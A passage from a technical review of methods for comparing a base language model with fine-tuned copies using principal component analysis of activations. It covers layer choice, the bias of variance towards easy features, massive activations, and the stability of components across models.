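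These experiments used older models, but the method still gives usable results on a newer one. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats causal tracing on Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model from Google. It edits facts in layers 3 to 10, where the effects of disabling the feed-forward parts and disabling attention differed most. These layers are all in the first half of the network.

In a comparison of two models, the token therefore matters as much as the layer. At the word *cake*, the middle layers might contain an implanted temperature alongside many other attributes of cakes, even if the prompt is about icing. If the prompt asks for the temperature, it should stand out more at the last token, because attention has selected it. So the late layers at the last token are a sensible place to look, as long as the prompt asks for the fact.

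Meng and colleagues also changed facts by editing a feed-forward matrix in one middle layer, so that the vector for a subject produced a new attribute. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and colleagues, 2023) raises an important objection to treating the middle layers as the place where a model keeps its facts. A successful edit does not show that the layer was necessary or the best choice, and Hase and colleagues found that the results of causal tracing do not predict which layer is best to edit. This matters less to a researcher who only records activations, since causal tracing concerns how a model retrieves a fact, not where someone could insert one. But fine-tuning does insert facts, and often changes many layers at once. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store a given fact equally well. We therefore cannot assume that a model recalls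 an implanted fact at the same depth as the facts it learned in pre-training.

The middle layers also seem to represent the general content of a text better than the last layer does. *Layer by Layer* (Skean et al., 2025) tested each layer's activations as summaries of texts on a benchmark of tasks such as classification. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last, by 2 to 16 per cent on average, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model. The paper suggests that these layers discard low-level noise but have not yet lost too much information.

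*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review of related work, describes a study of multilingual models in which the similarity between languages rose until about three quarters of the way through the network and then fell. If that pattern is general, a researcher who records only the last quarter starts where content shared across languages begins to give way to the wording of the output. But these results concern broad properties such as topic and meaning, so they do not show that a middle layer would be better for finding one changed temperature.

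### Evidence that fine-tuning changes late layers most

Much of the case for late layers comes from work between 2019 and 2024 on *encoders* such as BERT. These models turn text into vectors, usually for classification, and do not write text as a chatbot does. They are small by current standards, with about 110 million weights. This work is now mostly of historical interest, but it helps explain why people look at the last layer.

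Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, fine-tuned the 12-layer version of BERT on each of three tasks and compared the resulting models with the original using *representational similarity analysis* (RSA). RSA computes how similar every pair of inputs is within each model, then correlates the two sets of similarities. In the model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, even the second-to-last layer had a similarity of 0.84 with the original. The model trained to find answers in a passage stayed close to the original up to layer 7 and then diverged quickly. Training on grammatical analysis changed the model from about layer 4 or 5 onwards. For the two tasks that Merchant and colleagues checked, the late layers changed more on texts like the fine-tuning data than on sentences from Wikipedia.

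We should expect some of this growth simply because layers add to the residual stream. In a model with the design described earlier, if fine-tuning leaves the embeddings alone, the difference between the two models' activations after layer l is

δₗ = (Δa₁ + Δf₁) + (Δa₂ + Δf₂) + … + (Δaₗ + Δfₗ)

where Δa and Δf are the changes in what attention and the feed-forward part add at each layer. Unless these changes cancel, the difference grows with depth even if training altered every layer equally. A large difference in the last layer is therefore weak evidence that the last layer learned anything. Merchant and colleagues have better evidence from an experiment in which they froze the lower layers and trained only the upper ones. On the sentence-pair task, accuracy did not fall much unless they froze the last two layers as well.

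Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, studied three other encoders on twelve tasks. In two of them, RoBERTa and ALBERT, the late layers became very similar to one another and unlike any layer of the original model. These layers also added little to performance. A RoBERTa model trained to classify Yelp reviews scored 96.1 with all 12 layers and 95.5 without the last four. In that model, a researcher's choice of late layer would hardly matter. The third encoder, ELECTRA, did not show this pattern, and removing its late layers quickly lowered its performance.

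*Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) also reports large differences between encoders. Fine-tuning changed mainly the top layers of BERT and ELECTRA but much more of XLNet. It also removed information. On a probe-based score for grammatical relations, where 1 means no better than guessing, XLNet's last layer fell from 7.3 to 3.1 and BERT's from 11.1 to 9.8. A late layer can therefore change a lot by losing information that the new task does not need and that earlier layers still have.

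### Two components in a clinical classifier

Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnosing Transformers*, provide the most detailed example of PCA on the final layers of fine-tuned models. Their framework, SUFO, combines PCA with probes, RSA and a study of outliers. They applied it to five encoders, each with 110 million weights, fine-tuned on four tasks using 2,907 pathology reports on men whose prostates were removed because of cancer. Two tasks were to extract the primary and secondary Gleason grades, which measure how aggressive the tumour looks, with three possible answers for each. The other two were yes-or-no questions about whether there was tumour at the edge of the removed tissue and whether it had invaded the seminal vesicles.

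The encoders differed mainly in their pre-training text. BERT and TNLR were pre-trained on general text, and PubMedBERT only on abstracts of biomedical papers. BioBERT was BERT trained further on biomedical abstracts, and Clinical BioBERT was BioBERT trained further on hospital notes. RSA on 1,000 reports showed the familiar pattern, in which the difference from the original model began in the middle layers and grew towards the output. Hsu and colleagues also tracked the components over 25 rounds of training. On the primary grade, the models with biomedical pre-training began to separate the answers at about the sixth round, and BERT and TNLR at about the ninth.

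In the final layer of the fine-tuned models, the first two principal components explained 95 per cent of the variance on average. To check whether these components mattered for the task, Hsu and colleagues removed all 768 components and restored them one at a time, from least variance to most. Performance rose sharply when they restored the last two, PC2 and PC1.

Most reports formed clusters by label on a plot of the two components. Hsu and colleagues collected the reports that fell outside the clusters and asked a urologist whether a person would find them hard to classify, and why. The urologist found some with wrong labels and some that contradicted themselves. Others gave several grades that had to be combined, left the answer open to interpretation, or did not contain it.

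| Model | Pre-training text | F1 on primary grade | Hard outliers | Of these, answer missing or report cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | General | 0.86 | 6 | 0 |
| TNLR | General | 0.76 | 7 | 1 |
| BioBERT | General, biomedical | 0.93 | 2 | 1 |
| Clinical BioBERT | General, biomedical, hospital notes | 0.96 | 8 | 3 |
| PubMedBERT | Biomedical only | 0.77 | 11 | 5 |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, here averaged over the possible answers. Hsu and colleagues conclude that Clinical BioBERT and PubMedBERT are better at detecting missing medical information. They may be right, but the evidence is eight reports picked out by those two models and two by the other three. PubMedBERT also had one of the lowest scores on the primary grade, so a model that picks out more of these reports is not necessarily better at the task.

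The similarity of the final layers matters more for our purposes. Models trained on very different text all had most of their final-layer variance in two components, and those components mostly reflected the labels. The differences that might reflect medical knowledge were in a few unusual reports, and shares of explained variance would not reveal them.

### From classifiers to text generators

A classifier's final layer collapses in this way because few of its directions affect the output. A classifier with C possible labels computes C scores, and adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so at most C − 1 directions in the final layer affect them. Training increases the distances between labels along those directions, and keeping other differences between the inputs does not lower the loss (the error that training reduces).

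The averages of the C groups also span at most C − 1 dimensions. Once the distances between groups are much larger than the spread within them, C − 1 components explain nearly all the variance. Two components are therefore enough for a Gleason grade with three answers, and one is enough for a yes-or-no question. This fits Matton and de Oliveira's finding that the number of components that gained variance was close to the number of classes.

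A text generator chooses among 128,256 tokens rather than three labels. Its final layer is 4,096 dimensions wide, nearly every direction in that layer changes some of the token scores, and varied prompts call for many different next tokens. Nothing in its training pushes all these activations into two dimensions. If PCA on a generator's final layer gives two dominant components, that does not show that fine-tuning reduced the model's knowledge to two categories.

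The test inputs can also produce a similar collapse. If the answer to every prompt is *True* or *False*, the final activations vary mainly along one direction, whatever else the model could write. The components then describe the format of the questions, which may have happened in Zhang and colleagues' work. Open-ended prompts avoid this, but their first components may only separate prompts answered with a number from those answered with a noun. Using activation differences does not solve this problem, because they cannot reveal a fact that is not needed to process the prompt or predict the next token.

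### Choosing a layer

Late layers are thus likely to contain a fact that the prompt asks for at the token where the researcher records the activation. They are much less reliable for a fact that the model has learned but does not need there. The best place to start depends on the question:

| Question | Where to start |
|---|---|
| Do the models predict different next tokens? | Last token, final layer |
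| Do they retrieve different facts when asked? | Last token, from the middle layers to just before the final one |
| Does a subject bring up different facts, whatever the prompt asks? | Subject's last token, early and middle layers |
| Do they represent the topic or meaning of a text differently? | Middle layers |

These are only starting points, since the best layer also depends on the prompts. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) asked eight chat models to pick the two words out of 16 most closely related to each of 5,000 nouns. They compared the similarities between nouns implied by these choices with the similarities between the nouns' activations at each layer. The match was best about 30 per cent of the way through the network when the activations came from prompts about the noun itself, such as a question about its meaning. With the same models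 and nouns, it was best at about 72 per cent when they averaged the activations over 50 ordinary sentences containing the noun.

It is therefore better to repeat the comparison at every layer than to choose one in advance. This takes little extra computation, because a single run of a model computes all its layers. For 1,000 prompts and one token position, the activations of two 32-layer models take up about half a gigabyte at two bytes per number. It is also better to measure the size of the interaction at both the subject's last token and the prompt's last token in each layer. If an implanted fact follows the route Meng and colleagues propose, the difference should appear first at the subject and then at the end of the prompt. Shares of explained variance are a poor guide to which layer is best, partly because a few very large coordinates can dominate PC1 in some layers.

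A sweep also creates more chances to find a pattern by accident. Five components in each of 32 layers make 160 lists of prompts to interpret, and a few will probably look meaningful even if the models do not differ in any interesting way. The researcher can guard against this by using half of the prompts to choose the layer and component, then checking whether the same pattern appears in the other half.

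## Whether variance measures what matters to the model

Even when the right prompt, token and layer bring a fact into the activations, PCA reveals it only if it accounts for enough variance, because researchers usually inspect only two to five components out of thousands. There is good evidence against the assumption behind this practice, that the model relies most on what varies most. Small networks can use a feature with very little variance, and some language models have directions with enormous variance that hardly affect their output.

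### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute several features that mattered equally to the task but differed in difficulty. In the simplest experiment, the network receives 32 binary inputs and gives two binary outputs. The easy output copies one input. The hard output is the parity of four other inputs, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The network has to learn to ignore the remaining inputs, which are random. The paper's appendix describes 64 inputs, with the easy value repeated in four of them, but a single copy gave similar results. The network computes both outputs directly from its last hidden layer, which has 64 units, so each set of inputs produces a 64-dimensional activation.

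By the end of training, the network got both outputs right on every test example. Lampinen and colleagues then used linear regression to predict the activations from each feature separately, and measured how much of the variance each explained. According to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which discusses the same experiment, the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one around 5 per cent. On a plot of the first two principal components, the activations formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and parity had no visible effect. Someone who saw only this plot might conclude that the network had learned only to copy an input.

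Lampinen and colleagues also tested how many components the network needed. When they kept only the first two, it still got every easy output right, but its parity answers stayed at chance until they kept at least four. In networks trained on more easy features, parity appeared in even lower-ranked components.

A feature with little variance can still determine an output, because the weights applied to it can be large. When Lampinen and colleagues pushed activations along one feature's direction, they could flip that feature's output for every input without changing the other output. Parity needed a smaller push than the other feature.

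The same applies to the final layer of a language model. Let w be the difference between the rows of the unembedding matrix for *450* and *350*, after multiplying by the constants in the final normalisation. If we ignore differences in the length of the activations, the gap between the two logits is proportional to w · x. Scores on different components are uncorrelated, so the variance of w · x is a sum with one term per component:

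(w · v₁)² λ₁ + (w · v₂)² λ₂ + …

Suppose PC1 has a variance of 100 and w · v₁ is 0.01, so its term is 0.01. If PC50 has a variance of only 0.25 but w · v₅₀ is 2, its term is 1, a hundred times as large. A researcher could rank components by these terms instead of by variance, but would first have to guess which tokens to compare.

### Why some features get more variance

The order of learning partly explains the gap in variance. The network learned the easy feature almost at once and parity much later. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on parity first and added the easy feature later, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still had more variance. Its variance kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while performance on parity was improving fastest.

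The other part is that a network can encode a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, it can compute whether two inputs differ as "at least one is on, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and the intermediate steps leave different patterns in the activations. A regression on the final yes-or-no value misses much of this activity. Lampinen and colleagues therefore repeated the regression with every possible pattern of the relevant inputs (16 for the parity of four). A large gap in variance between the easy and hard features remained if the network had learned both together. If it had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature had slightly more variance.

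Rarity also reduces the variance a feature explains. Features present in 10 per cent of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50 per cent, although the network computed both perfectly.

Some of these results also hold in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. In the last layer before the output, simpler features and features with more possible answers generally had more variance. For example, the identity of the noun in a given role in a sentence had much more variance than whether that noun was singular or plural. This suggests that an open question about a temperature may give a larger signal than a true-or-false question about the same fact.

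The bias sometimes reverses. In the simple networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and the widely used Adam optimiser, the hard feature accounted for slightly more variance. In one type of image network, shape accounted for more variance than colour, although the network learned colour first. We therefore cannot correct for the bias by assuming that its direction and size are constant.

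### What this suggests about fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model learns an implanted fact after almost everything else and from relatively few documents. If the results from small networks also hold for language models, new knowledge should tend to have less variance than comparable knowledge from pre-training, and may appear only in minor components. This would fit the overlap on the first two components in *Fresh in memory*.

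But this inference comes from much smaller models, and there are reasons to doubt that it fully applies here. When Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers on one feature at a time, the effect of order seemed weaker than in the simpler networks, at least near the output. Learning an oven temperature also means associating a subject with a value, as the model does for thousands of other facts, which isn't hard in the way that parity is. And if the prompt asks for the temperature, the final activation has to move far enough to make *450* more likely than *350*, however late the model learned it.

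The inference is also less worrying for activation differences, where the fact competes mainly with other changes from fine-tuning, which the model also learned late. The fact may still be at a disadvantage, because a change of style that applies to every document is probably easier to learn than one temperature and appears more often in the training data.

### Similar activations, different functions

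If easy features dominate the activations, two models can look alike because they share those features. *Representation biases* gives an example using representational similarity analysis, the method that Merchant and colleagues applied to BERT. A network trained on both an easy and a hard task looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. The network could do both tasks, so these comparisons were a poor guide to what it had learned.

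The opposite error also occurred. Networks trained on the same hard tasks sometimes looked less similar to one another than to networks that computed easy features of the same inputs. The networks trained on the hard tasks had learned the same functions but encoded them differently. This is probably less of a problem for two fine-tuned copies of one base model, because they start out identical. It could still affect new material, since the two copies may encode the same new fact differently.

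*Representation biases* also discusses an extreme case, *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer do calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. Decrypting the result gives the same answer as doing the calculation on the original data. The system therefore uses the information correctly at every step, but neither PCA nor a linear probe would find it in the intermediate values. There is no reason to think that language models do this, and such calculations are too slow for many practical purposes. The example shows only that a system can in principle compute something without encoding it in a readable form. We have to find out by experiment whether a particular model's encoding is readable.

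### Variance with little content

The largest component can also have little to do with the content of the prompts. In *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"?*, Wang, Dong and Shang (2021) compared the average of a sentence's token vectors with their first principal component. In the last layers of BERT and two similar models, the two were almost identical in direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.999. The result was much the same for tokens from unrelated sentences, and even for untrained models with random weights.

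This happens because their calculation does not subtract the average token vector. Without that step, PCA looks for the direction v with the largest average squared projection, which is

variance along v + (μ · v)²

where μ is the average vector. From the figures that Wang and colleagues give for BERT, μ accounts for about 39 per cent of the average squared length of a token's vector, more than any one direction of variation is likely to. PC1 therefore points almost exactly along μ. Two fine-tuned copies of the same model probably have similar averages, so if a researcher forgets to centre the data, their first components will match closely whatever the models have learned.

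Centring solves this problem, but it leaves differences in variance between coordinates unchanged. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found in *All Bark and No Bite* that a few "rogue dimensions" dominated the similarity between token vectors in the late layers of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. These are single coordinates, usually one to five out of 768, with averages far from zero and unusually large variance. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. When they removed that coordinate, the new similarities between tokens explained only 3 per cent of the variance in the original ones.

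Timkey and van Schijndel then set individual coordinates to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated similarity barely changed the predictions. In BERT, the coordinates' influence on similarity matched their effect on predictions more closely. In all four models, the dominant coordinates responded strongly to full stops, to the first position in the text, or to both. A component dominated by such a coordinate may therefore show only which positions in the text the tokens came from.

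### Massive activations and attention sinks

Larger models have even more extreme values at a few tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) use the term *massive activations* for single coordinates, not whole vectors, whose size is over 100 and roughly 1,000 or more times the median. In LLaMA-2-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, they occur in two of the 4,096 coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest averages about 2,557 and the second about −1,507, while the median size is 0.2.

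The same tokens attract much of the model's attention, so researchers call them *attention sinks*. The attention weights at each position must add up to 1, and a common explanation is that sinks receive the weight that isn't useful elsewhere.

The model depends on these large values but hardly uses their variation. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA-2-7B, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69 to 37 per cent. Setting the same four values to their averages did not noticeably change accuracy. The values act as constants that the model stores at convenient tokens.

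In PCA, a constant present at some tokens and absent at others becomes variance. Suppose a researcher records every token of many 100-token texts, and only the first token of each text has the two large values. Those values add about 65,000 and 22,000 to the variance, by the formula s² q (1 − q) with q = 0.01. Because they occur together, their variance lies along a single direction and totals about 87,000. If every other coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.5, the total variance of those coordinates is about 1,000. PC1 then explains nearly 99 per cent of the variance but shows only whether a token came first. Something similar may explain why PC1 was so dominant in the middle layers of Pythia-160M.

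Averaging over tokens does not avoid the problem. A value of 2,557 at the first token adds 51 to the average for a 50-token text but 26 for a 100-token text, so PC1 may measure text length. Using only the last token is safer, but some models also have massive activations at punctuation or short words. In Mixtral-8x7B they can occur at *of*, which is the last word of *The Colosseum is in the city of*.

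Many late layers have this problem. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early layers add them, and they stay in the residual stream until late layers cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In Llama 3 8B, only the feed-forward part of the last layer cancels them. PC1 could therefore be completely different at layers 31 and 32 of that model, even though the two layers contain much the same information about the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found that changing a model's design can prevent massive activations without making it worse at predicting text, so future models may not have them.

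These constants can make two models look more alike or more different than they are. If fine-tuning doesn't change them, both models have nearly the same PC1, which looks like agreement. If it changes the largest one by just 1 per cent, the difference at that token is about 26, almost the length of an ordinary activation in the example above. This is also a problem for PCA on activation differences.

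### Removing unwanted variance

The simplest remedy is to leave out the first token. This usually loses no information about the prompts, because the first token can attend only to itself, so its activation is the same for every prompt that begins with the same start-of-text marker. The researcher can find other sinks by listing the tokens whose activations have the largest norms. Leaving out all of those is riskier, since some may be tokens where the model uses the fact. Any token left out for one model should also be left out for the other, so that the two sets of activations still correspond.

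Another option is to divide each activation by its length. The final normalisation does nearly the same thing, so dividing by length at the final layer removes little that affects the prediction. Length matters more at earlier layers, because it determines how much later layers' additions can change the vector's direction. If an activation has one very large coordinate, dividing by length also shrinks the other coordinates.

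*Standardising* gives every coordinate a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Timkey and van Schijndel compared it with other remedies by checking how well similarities between word vectors matched human ratings. Standardising worked best overall, and after it the late layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones. A few outsized coordinates may therefore cause some of the apparent loss of meaning in late layers.

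However, standardising treats every coordinate as equally important. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets as much weight as one with a standard deviation of 3, even if the first coordinate's variation is noise. A researcher comparing two models should standardise both with the same averages and standard deviations. The components are also in rescaled units, so the researcher has to multiply each entry of a component by that coordinate's standard deviation before projecting the component through the unembedding matrix.

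Some researchers instead subtract the average and delete the top few components. Timkey and van Schijndel tested a proposal to delete about one component for every hundred dimensions, which would be 41 in a model with a width of 4,096. It worked in most layers but failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. It also relies on the top components containing nothing useful. In Lampinen and colleagues' network, it would delete the easy feature, which half of the network's task depends on.

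The strongest form of rescaling is *whitening*, which divides the score on each component by that component's standard deviation, so that every direction has the same variance. Running PCA again on the same data is then pointless, because no direction stands out. It is more useful to whiten both models' activations with the base model's components and then look for directions in which the fine-tuned model's activations vary more than the base model's. This can reveal a small change in a direction where the base model's activations hardly vary.

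But whitening also magnifies noise, because it divides the smallest components by numbers close to zero. With 1,000 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, over 3,000 directions have no variance, and the researcher has to leave them out or choose an arbitrary minimum to divide by. *Representation biases* makes a more general objection to ignoring variance. In the network with two outputs and 64 hidden units, only two dimensions of the last hidden layer can affect the outputs, so weighting all 64 equally gives most of the weight to dimensions that are irrelevant to the network's behaviour.

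### Components that fail on new inputs

Researchers could try to avoid these problems by keeping enough components to reproduce a model's behaviour. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) show why this approach depends on the test inputs. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences made from 20 types of bracket, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

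Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer's attention, which compares vectors called queries with vectors called keys to set how much weight each earlier token gets. They computed the main directions of these vectors from 1,000 training sequences and discarded the other directions. With only four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on sequences with familiar structures. On new structures, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often made different predictions.

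These results come from queries and keys in a very small model, but they probably apply to late-layer activations too. The discarded directions mattered only for inputs unlike the ones used to find the components. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the harder cases may depend on more complex features, which have less variance. Two fine-tuned models could similarly look the same on the main components of ordinary prompts but differ on unusual ones. Friedman and colleagues also found gaps in larger models that predicted computer code. The gaps varied in size between kinds of prediction and seemed smaller where many nearby clues contributed to the answer.

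### A leading component that models use

Sometimes the largest components do matter, as in Hsu and colleagues' clinical classifiers. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case in models that generate text.

They collected questions that mainly require reasoning, such as school mathematics problems, and questions that mainly require recall, such as the capital of a country. For MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o score how much reasoning each question needed. At each layer, they subtracted the average last-token activation for recall questions from the average for reasoning questions. In four models with seven to nine billion weights, this direction separated the two groups in the middle layers, across subjects and languages. PC1 captured most of the difference.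 In Llama 3 8B, the questions' positions along the direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with their GPT-4o scores.

To test whether the models used the direction, Hong and colleagues added it to the activations while the models answered reasoning questions, and subtracted it for recall questions. Here is the accuracy before and after, in per cent:

| Model | MMLU-Pro, recall | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
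|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.1 → 48.3 | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8 → 43.6 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19.4 → 25.0 | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 |

Some improvement is unsurprising, since they chose the intervention strength that worked best on separate validation questions. The effects of varying that strength are better evidence. Adding more of the direction improved all four models on mathematics, and subtracting it improved their recall, so the direction does affect how the models answer.

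It is less clear that the direction represents reasoning as such. GPT-4o was instructed to add 0.5 to a question's score if the question contained numbers, and any score above 0.5 counted as reasoning, so the direction may partly reflect the presence of numbers. The evidence about PC1 is also indirect, because Hong and colleagues intervened on the difference between the two averages rather than on PC1 itself.

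The choice of questions also helps explain why the direction appeared as PC1. Like the cake prompts, the questions were split roughly evenly between two groups, which maximizes the variance due to the difference between them. With ordinary text, the same direction might rank much lower, even though the model would use it in the same way.

Hong and colleagues found very similar patterns along this direction in the base and chat versions of three of the four model families. A leading component can therefore matter to both models without showing any difference between them. In the cake example, it might separate a question about oven temperature from an arithmetic problem in both models, but it would not show which model answers 450 °F.

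## Whether the components of two models can be matched

Even if a new fact has enough variance to appear among one model's leading components, the researcher still has to find the corresponding component in the other model or show that there isn't one. Researchers usually match components by rank, comparing PC1 with PC1 and PC2 with PC2, but a component can change rank or direction when the model has barely changed. This problem mainly affects comparisons in which each model gets its own PCA, because pooled PCA and PCA on activation differences produce a single set of components.

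### Components that swap or turn

The researcher can easily handle arbitrary signs by taking the absolute value of the cosine between two components, or by flipping the sign of one so that the two models' scores correlate positively.

Changes in the order of the components are harder to handle. Suppose that in model A the topic of the prompt has a variance of 9 and its length has a variance of 8.8, while in model B these values are swapped. PC1 is then the topic in A and the length in B. The cosine between the two PC1s is 0, although the models are almost the same.

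Components can also turn into mixtures. If two eigenvalues are exactly equal, every direction in the plane of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector, so PCA has no reason to return one rather than another. If they are nearly equal, a tiny change can decide the result. Let A's covariance matrix have λ₁ and λ₂ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let B's be the same except for a small number c off the diagonal, which means that topic and length have become slightly correlated. B's PC1 then differs from A's by an angle θ, where

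tan 2θ = 2c / (λ₁ − λ₂)

Here is the effect of the same change, c = 0.5, with a large and a small gap between the eigenvalues:

| | Large gap | Small gap |
|---|---|---|
| Variances in A | 9 and 4 | 9 and 8.8 |
| Correlation between topic and length in B | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Angle between the two PC1s | 5.7° | 39.3° |
| Cosine between the two PC1s | 0.995 | 0.77 |
| Largest angle the Davis–Kahan bound allows | 11.5° | No limit |

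The last row uses the Davis–Kahan theorem, which limits how far leading components can turn. Roughly, they cannot turn much if the change in the covariance matrix is small compared with the gap between the last eigenvalue the researcher keeps and the first one left out. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) gives a convenient version for the first k components:

sin Θ ≤ 2 ‖S_B − S_A‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁)

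Θ is the largest angle between the two sets of components, in a sense explained below. For k = 1 it is the angle between the two PC1s. The eigenvalues are those of A, and ‖S_B − S_A‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference between the covariance matrices. In the example it is 0.5. With the large gap, the right-hand side is 1/5, so the angle is at most 11.5°. With the small gap, it is 1/0.2 = 5, and since no sine exceeds 1, the bound does not restrict the angle.

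This version comes from *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014), which removed a condition on the eigenvalues of the second matrix. A researcher can therefore judge which components are likely to be stable from the base model's eigenvalues alone. *G-HIVE* (2025) states the result for any run of consecutive components, with a bound that depends on the smaller of the eigenvalue gaps above and below the run. PC3 on its own therefore needs an eigenvalue well separated from those of both PC2 and PC4. Eigenvalues usually get closer together further down the ranking, so lower components tend to be less stable.

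Even when two components are unstable, the plane they span can be stable. In the small-gap example, the change mixes topic and length but brings in no other direction, so PC1 and PC2 span the same plane in both models. If the third eigenvalue is 1, the relevant gap for the pair is 7.8, and the bound limits the plane's rotation to 7.4° for any change of the same size. Comparing groups of components that have a clear gap after them is often better than comparing single components.

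### Too few inputs

Components also become unreliable when there are fewer inputs than dimensions. Suppose a model's activations are pure noise, with a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 directions, and the researcher has 200 prompts. The total variance is about 4,096, but PCA can spread it over at most 199 components, so their average variance is about 21, even though the true variance in every direction is 1. Another 200 prompts would give an unrelated set of components. If one direction had a true variance of 5, PCA would fail to pick it out. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so their top few components are more reliable, but the lower ones may be mostly noise.

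Giving both models the same prompts makes it harder to notice when a component depends on those prompts. Two copies of one base model respond to the peculiarities of a prompt set in much the same way, so their components can match closely and still fail to reappear with other prompts. A simple check is to run PCA on two random halves of the prompts within one model. If a component appears in only one half, it isn't worth looking for in the other model.

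### Why copies of one model share coordinates

A cosine between two models' components is meaningful only if the models use the same coordinates. Unrelated models do not, because a model can make the same predictions in any rotation of its coordinates. We can rotate a trained model's whole residual stream by multiplying everything that any layer adds to the stream by a rotation matrix Q and adjusting every matrix that reads from the stream to undo the rotation. (The constants in the normalisation can first be absorbed into the matrices that follow them.) Rotations preserve lengths and dot products, so the model makes exactly the same predictions, but all of its activations point in different directions.

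Versions of a model that differ only in their internal coordinates have the same training loss. The random starting weights largely determine which version training reaches, so two models trained separately have no common coordinates, and they often differ in width. Fine-tuned copies of a base model start with its coordinates and mostly keep them, because ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly.

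Principal components can differ more between two models than the activations do. Lu and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 27B, using a middle layer and the same responses for both. Each role's average activation vectors in the two versions had a cosine similarity above 0.99. The cosine similarities between the versions' first, second and third components were 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, the last of which corresponds to an angle of 34°. One likely reason is that these vectors have a large mean across roles. Centring subtracts this mean, so a difference that is small relative to the whole vector can be large relative to what remains.

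A rotation of that size is enough to change a component's label. At one end of PC3, the five most extreme roles were *archaeologist*, *collector*, *composer*, *philosopher* and *naturalist* in one version of Gemma, and *philosopher*, *simulacrum*, *virus*, *purist* and *avatar* in the other. Someone who labelled each list separately might call the first "solitary scholar" and the second "not human", and report a difference between the models that is mostly due to a moderate rotation.

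### Components across model families

Lu and colleagues also compared the chat version of Gemma with Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which share no coordinates with it or with each other. For each component, they listed its cosine similarity with every role vector in the same model, then correlated these lists between models. Two components match if they put the roles in a similar order, whichever way they point. Here are the correlations between components of the same rank:

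| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma and the other two |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | Above 0.92 | Above 0.92 |
| PC2 | 0.89 | Below 0.61 |
| PC3 | 0.56 | Close to 0 |

PC1 ran from role-playing to Assistant-like characters in all three models. This is good evidence that a leading component can have the same meaning in models with different designs and training data. But the agreement was mostly gone by PC3. The comparison pairs components by rank, so Gemma could still have something like Qwen's PC3 at a lower rank. Comparing every component of one model with every component of the other would show whether it does.

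The match also depends on the inputs. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 personality traits instead of roles, every correlation between models was at least 0.70 for the first three components, and the correlation between Qwen and Llama on PC3 was 0.91. They used the same models in both analyses, so the low correlations for roles are not a general measure of how much the models differ.

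Lu and colleagues recommend that later experiments define the main direction as the default Assistant's average activation minus the average over the roles, rather than by PCA, because PC1 may not correspond to the Assistant direction in other models. In the middle layer, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with PC1 in every model they tested. A direction defined by a contrast keeps its meaning from one model to the next, however much of the variance it explains, but the researcher has to know in advance which contrast to look for.

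### Comparisons that need no matching

Several tools compare whole sets of components, or whole sets of activations, without pairing components one to one.

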